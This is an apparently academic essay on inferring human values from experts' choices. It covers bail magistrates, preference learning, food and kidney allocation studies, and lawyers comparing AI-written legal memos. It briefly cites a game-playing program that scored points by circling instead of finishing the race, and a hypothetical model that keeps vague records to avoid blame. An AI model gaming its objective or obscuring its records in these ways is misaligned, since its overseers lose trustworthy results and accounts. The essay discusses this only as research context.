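A rule can predict decisions without describing how people reach them. Prosecutors may oppose bail for reasons that would have persuaded the magistrates anyway, in which case the bench would often agree with the prosecutor without deferring. Dhami argues against this in a 2003 article on the same courts, *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, accusing them of "passing the buck" and reporting that the earlier decisions by police, prosecutors and benches were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case. If so, magistrates who followed those decisions were not indirectly applying the Act's factors. However, Dhami's thesis mentions substantial correlations between the police decision and the defendant's previous convictions and record on bail. Those records were missing from most hearings, so it is hard to be confident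 either way.

In an experiment in the thesis, Dhami separated the prosecutor's request from the facts that might justify it by giving 81 magistrates invented cases with nine almost uncorrelated cues. Only about a fifth appeared to use the request. For most magistrates, a single-cue rule predicted decisions best, and that cue was often one named in the Act. The magistrates' own rankings of the nine cues barely matched the rankings inferred from their decisions, with an average correlation of 0.09. Of the 61 who seemed to rely on one cue, only 13 had ranked it first. According to The Independent's *JPs inconsistent on bail decisions erratic*, there were 27 cases plus seven repeats, which is few for detecting cues with small effects. The magistrates were highly confident in their decisions, but only a third decided all the repeated cases consistently.

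The magistrates therefore seem to have relied on the prosecution more in court than on paper. They may have wanted to make a good impression on a psychologist, or they may have deferred to the prosecution in court because they had little time and few records. *Moral Satisficing* (Gigerenzer, 2010) argues that moral behaviour generally depends on the environment as well as the mind. If so, a model trained on court decisions would learn the effects of court conditions, such as limited records, along with the magistrates' values.

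### Learning the rule or the duty

A defence lawyer who wants to know what a court will probably do tomorrow should use the short rule. Gigerenzer also offers a reason to follow such a rule, which is that when people can't know all the relevant facts, it can lead to better results than trying to weigh everything. He cites a theorem from economics that if one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting more of the others won't necessarily bring you closer to it. Magistrates who don't have the defendant's criminal record may therefore gain little by weighing the other facts, though a prosecutor who has read the police file may have better information.

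Dhami recorded the courts' decisions but not whether released defendants went on to abscond or offend, so the study can't show that deferring to prosecutors led to accurate decisions. Another reason to have a court decide, besides accuracy, is that it can check what the police and prosecution want. A model that learned the short rule could not do this. If prosecutors began to oppose bail more often, the model would impose conditions and custody more often, even if the defendants were no different. If prosecutors consulted the same model before making their requests, the first thing it checked, the prosecution's request, would already reflect its own advice.

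The magistrates also named the Act's factors when asked what mattered, and hardly any defended relying on the police. I expect most of them would prefer that a model advising on bail learn the duty, though nobody seems to have asked them this.

That is a problem for a developer who has only past decisions. A model trained on them will learn whatever predicts them best, which in the suburban court was the prosecutor's request. Adding the courts' official reasons might not help much. *The Practice of Pre-trial Detention in England & Wales* describes 2016 research by Cape and Smith, who found that hearings averaged only a few minutes and that courts often gave limited reasons for custody, especially when lay magistrates were sitting.

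### One set of decisions, many possible values

Perhaps a developer could look past the shortcuts and work out what the magistrates were aiming at. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that decisions alone can't reveal this. They divide a person's behaviour into two parts. The *reward function*, *R*, gives a score to each action in each situation and represents what the person wants. The *planner*, *p*, is whatever turns those wants into actions, including skill, habits and biases. Together they produce the *policy*, π, which specifies what the person does in every situation:

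$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees only the magistrates' policy, meaning the decisions they make in given circumstances. For magistrates who follow the short rule, at least three pairs of reward (what they value) and planner (how they turn those values into decisions) would produce the same decisions.

| Pair | What the magistrates want | How they pursue it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound values with shortcuts | To release everyone except defendants who pose a serious risk | They take the word of the prosecutor, the police or an earlier bench about the risk |
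| Self-protection pursued well | To avoid blame if a case goes wrong | They calculate, correctly, that nobody blames a bench for agreeing with other officials |
| A reward for whatever was done | One point for each decision that follows the rule, none for any other | They choose the action worth the most points |

The difference matters once a machine pursues the reward more competently than the magistrates did. Suppose it has the full file and plenty of time, and the prosecutor wants to hold a harmless defendant. With the first reward, the machine would release the defendant. With the second, it would side with the prosecutor and might look for other ways to avoid blame, such as keeping vague records. With the third, it would keep following the rule indefinitely, even when the rule is wrong.

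Watching more hearings wouldn't show which pair of planner and reward function is right, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows the entire policy. Any reward function fits that policy, since it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces the policy regardless. Even a desire to imprison harmless people is consistent with the record if the magistrates are bad enough at acting on it.

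The machine also cannot choose a policy that is safe under every possible reward function. Its *regret* is the reward it loses by not following the best policy for the true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the machine follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

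When several theories fit the facts, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Adding one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns a program for any pair of planner and reward that fits the magistrates' decisions into a program for their policy. The program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.

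The third pair comes very close to that minimum. Suppose a program for the short rule takes 300 characters. Code that awards a point for following the rule and chooses the action with the most points might add only 50, for a total of 350. A program for the first pair has to specify what counts as a serious risk, which shortcuts magistrates take and when they take them, and might need 3,000 characters. Simplicity therefore favours the third pair, from which we learn nothing about magistrates' values. It may also favour self-protection over sound values, because "choose the best action" is shorter than a list of shortcuts.

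Preferring simpler explanations cannot even distinguish a set of values from its opposite. Negating both the reward and the planner produces a model of magistrates who want injustice and reliably choose the worst way of getting it. This model predicts the same decisions as the original, and its program is barely longer.

Part of this argument is unproven. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right pair takes one character. The claim that sensible explanations are longer is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting how much detail about human bias such an explanation would need, and how often people disagree about what is rational. I find it plausible, since a sensible explanation has to reproduce the policy and also identify which parts of it are mistakes.

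People manage to work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about likely motives and mistakes that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and think a machine that had a few of them could infer the rest from behaviour. Language models are trained on text full of people explaining one another's conduct, so they probably start with many such assumptions, good and bad.

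### Assumptions about error

The commonest assumption in machine learning is that people choose what they want most of the time and err at random. In its standard form, the probability of choosing an option *c* rises with its expected utility, *U*(*c*):

$$P(c) \propto e^{\beta U(c)}$$

When β is zero, choices are random, and when β is large, the person almost always picks the best option. With two options and β set to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula that developers use to fit reward models.

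Random error could explain why magistrates decided the same case differently on two occasions, but it can't explain a habit. A study that Dhami cites found that magistrates agreed with the prosecution's request 95% of the time. Given only that figure, the formula implies that agreement is worth about 2.9 units of utility more than disagreement (the natural logarithm of 95/5). It would treat deference as something the magistrates value, even if they would be embarrassed to learn that they defer.

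Researchers have therefore tried to model particular mistakes, such as short-sighted planning, and to estimate them together with people's preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) worry that any list of such mistakes will leave out important biases. Rohin Shah and others proposed in 2019 to learn the biases from data as well, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that, without some limit on the mistakes people can make, their choices still cannot show which preferences they hold and which mistakes they make.

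They suggest assuming that people are *resource-rational*, meaning that they make good use of limited time, information and brainpower. On this view, magistrates who have seven minutes and no access to the defendant's criminal record ask what the prosecutor wants because that is the easiest useful clue to get, and they would consider more if they could. This makes the first pair more plausible than the third. It does not rule out the second, because magistrates who only want to avoid blame would save effort too. A researcher could try to separate the first and second pairs by changing who gets the blame, for example by comparing decisions made anonymously with decisions published under the magistrates' names.

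### Statements as more evidence

A developer can also use what the magistrates say. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats many kinds of human behaviour as choices that carry information about what a person wants. These include demonstrations, comparisons, and pushing a robot away or turning it off. A magistrate's answer to a questionnaire can count as a choice too, because the magistrate could have written something else.

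How much it reveals depends on who else would give the same answer. Suppose a developer thinks a magistrate is equally likely to be dutiful or self-protective. Both types would make the same decisions in court, so those decisions leave the odds even. If 90% of dutiful magistrates would list the Act's factors on a questionnaire, but so would 80% of self-protective ones, a magistrate who lists them is dutiful with probability

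$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.8} \approx 53\%$$

The developer has learned almost nothing from the questionnaire. Suppose the developer then shows the magistrate the three-question rule and offers the full file before the prosecutor speaks. If 60% of dutiful magistrates would accept the file but only 20% of self-protective ones would, acceptance raises the probability that the magistrate is dutiful from 53% to 77%. How the magistrate responds to the discrepancy is much better evidence than a list of approved factors.

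The proof also applies to statements, because speaking is behaviour. The percentages in this example are assumptions about how honestly different people speak. Armstrong and Mindermann add that even the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values. But developers can test some assumptions about honesty by checking statements against choices, as researchers did with the Norwegian doctors.

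### Preferences or the standards of a role

The best-known argument for relying on behaviour, despite its ambiguity, comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argues that people can't write down everything they care about, and that a capable machine given an incomplete objective may do great harm in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a harmless example, in which a program trained to play a boat-racing game learned to crash round in circles because that scored more than finishing the course. Russell proposes that machines should aim to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain what those are, with human behaviour as their main evidence. An uncertain machine has a reason to ask permission and to let people switch it off, because their objections are evidence of what they want.

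Russell's proposal doesn't imply that a bail model should copy magistrates. He acknowledges that preferences are hard to infer from behaviour, and the preferences of defendants, victims and the public would also count.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong target for AI alignment. People construct preferences from reasons and values, and those preferences change over time and conflict across contexts. Aiming to satisfy preferences also provides no way to judge which ones are acceptable. For example, magistrates may want to finish before lunch, but that preference should not affect whether a defendant goes to prison. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards suited to its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on.

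For bail, this approach has a clear advantage because a developer can train a model to follow the Act without first discovering what magistrates privately want. If magistrates turned out to care only about avoiding blame, the standards for a court would be unchanged, but a developer following Russell would need to decide what to do with that information about their preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that current training methods confuse judgments about a particular standard with preferences all things considered. This difference affects what to ask experts. A developer could ask magistrates which of two decisions they prefer, or which is better justified under the Bail Act. A magistrate who finds a defendant repellent might well answer the two questions differently.

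A defender of Russell could reply that most people want courts to follow the law, so their preferences already include the standards of the role. That may be true, but someone would still have to separate this preference from the others that affect a decision. A more serious objection is that a role can have bad standards and the people affected may never agree on better ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their proposal as a research agenda and don't claim a decisive argument for it.

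Magistrates who agree on a standard still have to interpret it. The Bail Act lets a court hold a defendant when there hasn't been time to gather enough information, but it doesn't define "enough". When the answer to its last question was unknown, Dhami's best-fitting rule predicted unconditional release in the suburban court and conditional bail or custody in the London one, although the opposite assumption fit almost as well in both courts. A developer training a model on the Act would have to settle what the model should do in such cases, and could start by asking magistrates from both courts to decide some of them and defend their answers to each other.

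## Stated policies and case-by-case choices in allocating kidneys and food

Researchers working with a food charity built two models of each person's views, one from the person's choices and one from rules the person wrote. They then directly tested which model each person endorsed by asking the person to pick between them. Nobody seems to have run a similar test with magistrates, asking whether they would stand by a model of their decisions or a model of their duty.

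### Two models of the same person

412 Food Rescue is a nonprofit whose volunteers drive donated food to organisations that feed people. Someone has to choose a recipient for every donation. A nearby organisation saves the volunteer time, but a distant one may serve a poorer neighbourhood. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how researchers spent a year helping the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipients design an algorithm to recommend where each donation should go.

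Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two invented organisations should get a donation. The organisations differed in features such as travel time, number of clients, local poverty and income, and how recently they had received food. The researchers then fitted a weighted sum of these features to the answers, using a close relative of the Bradley–Terry formula.

In a second session, participants wrote a scoring rule that set how many points an organisation should get for factors such as a high poverty rate or a short drive. They tried the rule on three to five comparisons and adjusted it. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons so that the researchers could retrain the learned model.

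Before the last session, participants answered 50 new comparisons. A researcher then showed them graphs of both models, labelled only X and Y, and went through every case where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Of the 15 people who completed these steps, ten said the learned model represented their thinking better and five chose their own rules.

The learned models also predicted new answers somewhat better than the written rules did. For the 14 people with complete data, the models matched an average of 83% of the new answers, compared with 78% for the rules. The learned model was more accurate for ten people and the rules for three, with one tie. Some gaps were large. For one volunteer, the learned model matched only 56% of the new answers, while the rules matched 80%.

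The ten-to-five split is weak evidence, because fifteen people choosing by coin toss would split at least that unevenly about 30% of the time. The final session may also have favoured the learned models. Participants saw each case where a model had contradicted their answers, which would make the more predictive model look more like them. They might have chosen differently if the researcher had shown them where each model would send a year's worth of food.

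Writing rules also influenced some of the choices used to train the learned models. One volunteer at first favoured small organisations in some comparisons and large ones in others. While writing rules, the volunteer decided that size shouldn't matter, then tried to apply that principle in the next round. Many participants preferred the learned model because they had built it last, so it reflected their current thinking. The study therefore compares written rules with choices that people often made after writing rules. Choices made without that preparation might have won less support.

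### Why people picked one or the other

Some participants liked the learned model because it weighted the features with more nuance. Written rules often assigned points in steps, for example giving every drive under half an hour the same score. Four of the five people who preferred their rules said the rules were better at including what mattered and leaving out what didn't. Their learned models had picked up patterns they disagreed with, such as giving more weight to organisations with more clients.

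The fifth person chose his rules, even though they matched only 76% of his answers and his learned model matched 90%. He thought a policy should come from principles instead of case-by-case decisions, and he didn't trust the answers he had given. A developer who went by predictive accuracy would have given him the learned model.

One of the charity's administrators had a similar conflict and resolved it the other way. Her rules favoured poor neighbourhoods, but in the comparisons, which reminded her of daily operations, she gave more weight to travel time. She liked the rules as a way to push herself beyond operational thinking, but she chose the learned model because she considered travel time and the date of the last donation most important in practice. A developer who always trusted rules or always trusted choices would have misrepresented one of these two people.

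The two methods also seem to have made people think about different things. Many participants found the comparisons emotional because they pictured real organisations. One described writing rules as "robotic", and another found writing them easier because it took the emotion out. Emotion could help someone notice a need that a rule overlooks, but it could also lead them to favour an organisation they know.

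The charity's own records, another source of observed choices, looked quite different. Staff had been sending 70% of donations to 20% of the organisations. Lee and colleagues say this wasn't a deliberate strategy and suggest that staff tended to remember the organisations they had used recently. A model trained on the records would have learned to concentrate donations in the same way.

The researchers instead combined the participants' models by letting them vote on each donation, and ran the resulting algorithm on 1,760 past donations. Under the staff's decisions, the half of the organisations that received least got about 5% of the donations. Under the algorithm, the corresponding half got about 20%, with no loss of efficiency. The magistrates Dhami studied also made different decisions in court than on paper. A developer who plans to train on "what experts choose" needs to specify whether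 that means choices made at work or choices made in a quiet setting with the relevant facts laid out.

### The same case on another day

The man who distrusted his own answers may have had good reason. Wu's study of people who label AI answers did not settle whether a person would make the same choice a week later. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied that question for decisions about kidney transplants.

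The participants chose which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight features, including years of life gained, number of child dependents, time on the waiting list, past violent crimes and drinking habits. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of these came up twice in every session, with the features and patients reordered each time so that people wouldn't recognise them. The main results cover 404 people who completed at least three sessions, usually about two days apart.

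When people saw the same case repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the case. They changed their answers least when one patient was better on seven of the eight features, and more often when the features were evenly divided between the two patients.

A rate of 20% has larger effects than it may seem. If someone departs from their usual answer one time in five, at random, then two of their answers to the same case will disagree with probability

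$$2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 32\%$$

A model given only the case could predict this person's answer at most 80% of the time. A developer who collects a single answer has a one-in-five chance of recording the less common one.

Instability made people harder to model. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each person's choices. Some people changed their answers to repeated cases, and some made choices that implied different weights from one session to the next. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who did both than for people who did neither. For most of the sessions used for training, the models of the unstable people also got worse as more time passed.

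People who gave steady answers changed in a more orderly way, tending to put more and more weight on whichever feature they already considered most important. They may have been settling on a view, in which case a developer should train on their later answers. Or they may have been getting tired and taking a shortcut, in which case the earlier answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't distinguish these explanations from choices alone, even by following people over time, and that developers also need to ask people for their reasons.

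The researchers asked people who completed all five sessions to rate how much each feature had influenced them and to rank the features. These people could also describe their strategy in words. An appendix compares these reports with the importance inferred from their choices. The ratings differed most from the inferred importance among the people who answered most consistently. They used few features but said that several more had mattered, much as Harries's GPs did. The evidence for a difference between the groups is borderline, and the difference didn't appear in the rankings or the written descriptions. Still, the results give developers no reason to assume that people who answer more consistently describe their own choices more accurately.

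These participants were members of the public judging invented patients. Transplant surgeons and kidney specialists know the medical facts and may have settled views about the trade-offs, but professional experience doesn't guarantee consistency, as Harries's GPs showed. The study may even understate how unstable the public's choices are, because those who returned for three sessions and passed the attention checks were probably more careful than the rest of the more than 1,400 people who started.

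### When inconsistent raters change the label

Inconsistent raters can change the combined results of human feedback, although developers usually hope that inconsistent answers will cancel out. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from two collections of human feedback on AI. The majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Purely random errors should have had little effect on the averages, so the inconsistent raters probably leaned in a particular direction.

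Some of those flips would happen whichever raters the researchers removed. If seven people vote 4–3 that a prompt is harmful and two of the four drop out, the verdict becomes 3–2 the other way. Removing inconsistent raters should therefore be compared with removing the same number at random. Even if it flips many more verdicts, the remaining labels aren't necessarily better. Some people are inconsistent because they aren't paying attention, but others see good arguments on both sides, and removing both groups would leave a panel that is more certain than the public.

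Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to find out why a rating is unstable before deciding what to do with it. Some raters may have no opinion and answer only because they have to, while others may form an opinion on the spot, influenced by the wording. For example, people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate". It makes sense to drop answers from raters with no opinion, but answers influenced by wording still carry some information about what the rater cares about.

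Consistency checks also miss differences in how raters interpret a word. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive", each will give consistent answers, but they will be answering different questions. The developer would need to ask the raters what they understood by the word.

### Good choices that add up to a bad policy

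Even stable and sincere choices can mislead a developer who wants to learn a policy. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that people often care about the overall pattern of decisions. They may want each district to get its fair share, or nobody to end up with nothing. How such a priority applies to one case depends on what happens in the others, and a comparison between two options leaves out that information.

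Suppose a charity manager has two truckloads of food for two districts. North has 60% of the people in need and South has 40%, and she wants to divide the food as close to those proportions as possible. Following Flanigan and Si's approach, we can score each allocation by squaring the gap between each district's actual share and its target, then adding the results. A lower score is better.

| Where the loads go | North's share | South's share | Score |
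|---|---|---|---|
| Both to North | 100% | 0% | 0.32 |
| One to each | 50% | 50% | 0.02 |
| Both to South | 0% | 100% | 0.72 |

A researcher asks her where the first load should go, without saying where the second will go. If the second load goes to South, sending the first to North improves the score from 0.72 to 0.02, a gain of 0.70. If the second load goes to North, sending the first to South improves the score from 0.32 to 0.02, a gain of 0.30. Since she doesn't know which will happen, she gives both possibilities equal weight and picks North. Asked about the second load in the same way, she picks North again.

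Both answers are reasonable, but a model that follows them sends everything to North. The manager would reject that result, because South gets nothing when each could have had one load. Testing how well the model predicts her answers wouldn't reveal the problem, since it matches her on every question.

Picking North in 60% of the comparisons wouldn't help her express her view either. The Bradley–Terry formula would turn the 60% into a slightly higher score for North, and a system that always sends food to the district with the higher score would still send every load there.

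Case-by-case choices can hide a priority completely. Suppose a man has to give two identical gifts to his sister and a stranger, and he gives equality a weight of 90% and family a weight of 10%. When someone asks him about one gift, equality favours the stranger if his sister gets the other gift and favours his sister if the stranger gets it. These two possibilities cancel, so only his preference for family affects his answer. A model trained on his choices would give his sister both gifts. If the best possible result for each priority counts as 1, he would value that outcome at 0.10 and one gift each at 0.95. Flanigan and Si prove that a developer can't recover a priority that cancels in this way by collecting more comparisons of this kind, even if the developer suspects it exists.

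The proof assumes that people weigh all the possibilities for the other cases evenly, but a developer can put some of the missing context into the question. Lee and colleagues did this by telling participants how recently each organisation had received food and how many donations it had received in the past three months. Someone who wanted to spread the food around could then favour an organisation that had gone without. That may help explain why the algorithm spread donations more evenly than the staff had.

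This works less well for kidneys. A patient normally needs only one, so fairness often depends on how many kidneys go to each group of patients, which a description of two individuals doesn't show. The developer could instead show people the results of two complete policies, with totals for each group, and ask which they prefer.

Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities in words, then using comparisons to work out the weight of each. The developer would also ask people to explain their answers. If new priorities came up, the developer would add them and reinterpret the earlier answers. In the example, the manager would say that food should be distributed according to need. The developer would then know that her two picks of North don't mean that South should get nothing.

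Turning her words into a formula is still difficult. "Food should follow need" could refer to the number of poor people in a district, how poor they are or how far they live from a shop. The explanations people give after choosing may also be guesses, as the earlier experiments on self-knowledge found. But this method asks people which patterns they want, and they may know that better than they know what caused a particular choice. Flanigan and Si haven't yet tested it with people.

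### Letting people say they can't decide

A forced choice can also hide that someone is torn. Flanigan and Si looked for signs of this in 20 interviews from an earlier study of kidney allocation, in which each person talked through three comparisons. They found hesitation, self-correction or explicit statements of difficulty in 18 of the 20. One participant had to choose between a patient who had a dependent and would live 10 more years and a patient who had no dependents and would live 20 more. The participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

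People have to choose a candidate even when they are torn. Flanigan and Si simulated what happens if torn people favour the candidate more like themselves and the developer treats every answer as a considered judgment. The learned rule lost an average of 2.6% of the value at stake in a decision, but in its worst single decision it lost 39% of the most that could be at stake. A developer could therefore be reassured by a low average error even though the system occasionally makes a terrible choice, which is a serious risk in allocating kidneys.

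Letting the simulated people say they couldn't decide made learning faster. In one setting, the program estimated their priorities closely after about 25 questions. A program that forced them to choose had more than three times the error even after 100 questions, though its assumptions about how they chose were correct. An "I can't decide" answer shows that the considerations on each side are roughly balanced, or that none of them matters much. Real people might use the option to avoid effort, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge, so the benefit would probably be smaller outside a simulation.

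### Models that follow a person's steps

Most of the models so far multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, but people interviewed about kidney allocation describe other ways of deciding. Some say they care whether a patient has any dependents but not how many. Others say they count the features that favour each patient and choose the patient with more.

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025, accepted for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference) describes models that can represent such steps. The model first learns how a person simplifies each feature. For example, the person might consider only whether a patient has dependents, not how many, ignore drinking habits, or count the first few extra years of life more than later ones. The model then combines the simplified features with a fixed rule,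 such as the Bradley–Terry formula, to predict which patient the person will choose.

Suppose someone gives 2 points to any patient with dependents and 0.2 points for each year of life gained. Patient A has one child and would gain 20 years. Patient B has four children and would gain 15. Both get the 2 points for dependents, so A wins by 1 point because of the five extra years. An ordinary weighted sum has to give every child the same value. At 0.8 points per child, B's three extra children would be worth 2.4 points, more than A's 1-point advantage, so the weighted sum would wrongly predict that the person chooses B.

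In tests on kidney allocation, the new models were at least as accurate as earlier ones. People's inconsistency limits how much more accurate any model could be.

The larger benefit is that people can read the result. A neural network can learn a threshold such as "any dependents", but people can't see that it has. Cousins and colleagues argue that a developer who can't see how a model decides also can't check whether it will work on a different task. A model could predict well on ordinary patients because few comparisons include both a patient with one child and a patient with four, then fail in a hospital where such comparisons are common.

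The new models also depend on what people say. Cousins and colleagues chose the kinds of steps to include partly because people had described using them, then used each person's choices to find out which steps that person took.

A model that accurately follows someone's steps will also copy steps the person wouldn't defend, such as a shortcut taken to get through 60 comparisons quickly. But if the rule is as readable as "any dependents: 2 points", a developer can ask the person whether a hospital should use it.

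## Lawyers judging documents by rubric and by direct comparison

A few features can describe a claim on donated food, so most people can read and check a rule about it, but a legal memo is harder to break down. A lawyer can score a memo against a rubric or say whether it is better than another memo. *JudgmentBench*, published in May 2026, compares these two methods using the same group of lawyers and the same tasks.

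The 30 tasks came from Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers. One was to write an indemnification clause that favours the client more, and another was to write questions for prospective jurors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the documents. Its instructions set the quality to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six dimensions: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. The model wrote 50 versions of each document at each level, so two lawyers rarely saw the same version.

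The 51 lawyers had 3 to 35 years of experience, with a median of ten. For each task, a lawyer received one document from each level. On about half of the tasks, the lawyer scored all three documents with Harvey's rubric. On the others, the lawyer compared them two at a time and had to pick a winner. No lawyer used both methods on the same task.

A pick counts as correct if it favours the document from the higher level. Rubric scores count as correct if that document gets more points, and a tie counts as half correct.

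| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judgments that match the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation after pooling the lawyers' judgments | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

To calculate the rank correlation, the researchers combined all the judgments on a task into one ordering of the three levels and compared it with the intended ordering. The correlation is 1 if the orderings match, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −1 if the order is reversed. The table gives the average over 30 tasks.

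### How modest judgments pool into a good ranking

A lawyer who is right two times in three is not very reliable, yet the pooled ranking is nearly perfect. Suppose three lawyers compare the same two levels, and each has a two-thirds chance of being right. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3 + 3\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right) = \tfrac{20}{27} \approx 74\%$$

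In the study, each pair of levels within a task received 17 picks on average. The chance that at least nine of 17 are right is

$$\sum_{k=9}^{17} \binom{17}{k}\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{17-k} \approx 92\%$$

The researchers pooled the picks with the Bradley–Terry formula instead of a majority vote, but the results are close to this estimate. In the pooled results, good documents ranked above intermediate ones in 93% of tasks, excellent above good in 83%, and excellent above intermediate in 97%.

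If rubric judgments were pooled like votes, 17 of them, each with a 54.2% chance of being right, would give the right order only about 64% of the time. Pooling would therefore widen the gap between the methods from 13 percentage points to about 28. The wider gap is the relevant one for a developer who collects many judgments on each pair, while comparisons keep only the 13-point advantage if the developer collects a single judgment.

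The calculation assumes that lawyers make their mistakes independently. A rough check supports this: two lawyers who each had an independent 66.9% chance of being right would agree 55.7% of the time, and pairs of lawyers in the study agreed 55.3% of the time. But the check can't detect a bias that all the lawyers share. If each has a two-thirds chance of picking the longer document, a majority of 17 lawyers will pick it 92% of the time, whether or not it is better.

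Averaging several graders' scores also makes absolute grades more reliable. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 reached 0.96. With a rubric, though, adding graders only brings the average closer to what the rubric rewards, so it won't help distinguish excellent work from good work if the rubric doesn't reward the difference.

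### Whose idea of quality

In this study, "right" means agreeing with an instruction that someone gave to a model, which is different from predicting an expert's decisions or matching what the expert endorses on reflection. The researchers had reasons to think the instruction worked. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience found the differences realistic, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 preferred the higher of two neighbouring levels about two times in three. They could have made the levels easier to tell apart, but they didn't want the comparisons to be trivial.

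Nagl objects that the instruction raised or lowered all six dimensions together. Real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are good at detecting such differences. An overall impression is enough to rank three documents when one is better in every respect, but it may be less reliable when one memo is thorough but vague and another is precise but incomplete. The researchers tested such mixed documents with GPT-5.4 as the judge, and comparisons kept a similar advantage, with 58% correct against 45% for rubrics. They did not repeat the test with lawyers.

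Models can also match the intended order more often than experts do. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 89% of its comparisons. A closely related model had written the documents, so the two may have similar standards for excellence.

The most senior lawyers agreed least with the intended order. Among lawyers with four to seven years in practice, 74.3% of picks matched it, compared with 55.5% of rubric judgments. Among those with 20 years or more, the figures were 55.7% and 50.6%, so the advantage of comparisons shrank from 19 points to five. This is weak evidence because the senior group had only seven lawyers. They may have judged carelessly or wanted something else from a memo, such as brevity. Both count as error in the study. A developer trying to capture expert values would need to know which it was, because the disagreement could reflect the senior lawyers' expertise.

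### Why the rubrics separated the levels so poorly

The rubrics had 2 to 26 criteria. When the researchers compared documents from different levels one criterion at a time, the scores were tied in about three-quarters of cases. In a rubric with 12 criteria that award points, only about three would distinguish an excellent document from an intermediate one, and those three would favour the excellent document 57% of the time.

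Many rubric criteria check whether a document includes something. In five of the rubrics, the researchers could match 80% of the items to one of their six dimensions, mostly completeness. Suppose two memos both name the correct filing form, but only one explains what happens if the client uses the wrong one. A criterion that awards points for naming the form scores both memos equally, while a lawyer reading them side by side can see the difference.

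Rubric scores also depended on who was scoring. Lawyers who scored the same document agreed moderately, at 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Comparison may reduce some of this disagreement because lawyers don't have to decide how strict to be. *JudgmentBench* can't confirm that, since different lawyers almost never compared the same two documents. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged paintings on several qualities, and they agreed more when comparing than when scoring in at least 14 of 15 combinations of quality and type of painting. The gap was largest for overall merit and conception and smallest for colour, so comparison may improve agreement most when the criterion is vague, though agreement doesn't make the experts right.

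How points are added up can also matter, as it did for the soybean rules. Harvey's rubrics deduct points for faults such as invented facts and irrelevant material. GPT-5.4 awarded excellent documents more points than intermediate ones (10.3 against 9.4), but it also deducted more (3.0 against 1.9). A longer document probably gives a grader more to object to. GPT-5.4's scores put excellent above intermediate in 37% of tasks with the deductions included and 83% without them. Dropping the deductions made little difference to the lawyers' scores.

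Other lawyers had written the rubrics, so the study compares lawyers' own choices with someone else's stated reasons. It can't show whether lawyers' choices express their values better than their own stated reasons do. Lawyers who wrote their own rubrics might include what matters most to them and apply the rubrics more consistently. Or they might leave out the hardest decisions, as surgeons did when they explained operations without an interviewer's help.

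### When the worse document is longer

The document from the higher level was longer in 99.3% of the pairs, and excellent documents were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. Choosing the longer document in each pair would therefore have recovered the intended order far better than the lawyers did.

The researchers ran a follow-up to test how much length had influenced the picks. Twelve of the lawyers returned for 300 comparisons. Each comparison repeated an earlier one with the same excellent document, but the model had rewritten the lower-level document to make it longer. If the excellent memo had 2,000 words and the other had 1,000, the new version had about 3,000, so the lower-level memo was now about 1,000 words longer than the excellent one instead of 1,000 words shorter.

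Before the change, the lawyers preferred the excellent document 70.3% of the time. Afterwards they preferred it 43.7% of the time. The researchers split the original advantage into a part associated with length, *L*, and a part due to everything else, *Q*:

$$50 + Q + L = 70.3 \qquad\qquad 50 + Q - L = 43.7$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives *L* = 13.3 points, which leaves *Q* = 7.0. Length accounts for 13.3 of the 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%. This estimate is imprecise because there were only 12 lawyers, and its 95% interval runs from about 44% to 94%.

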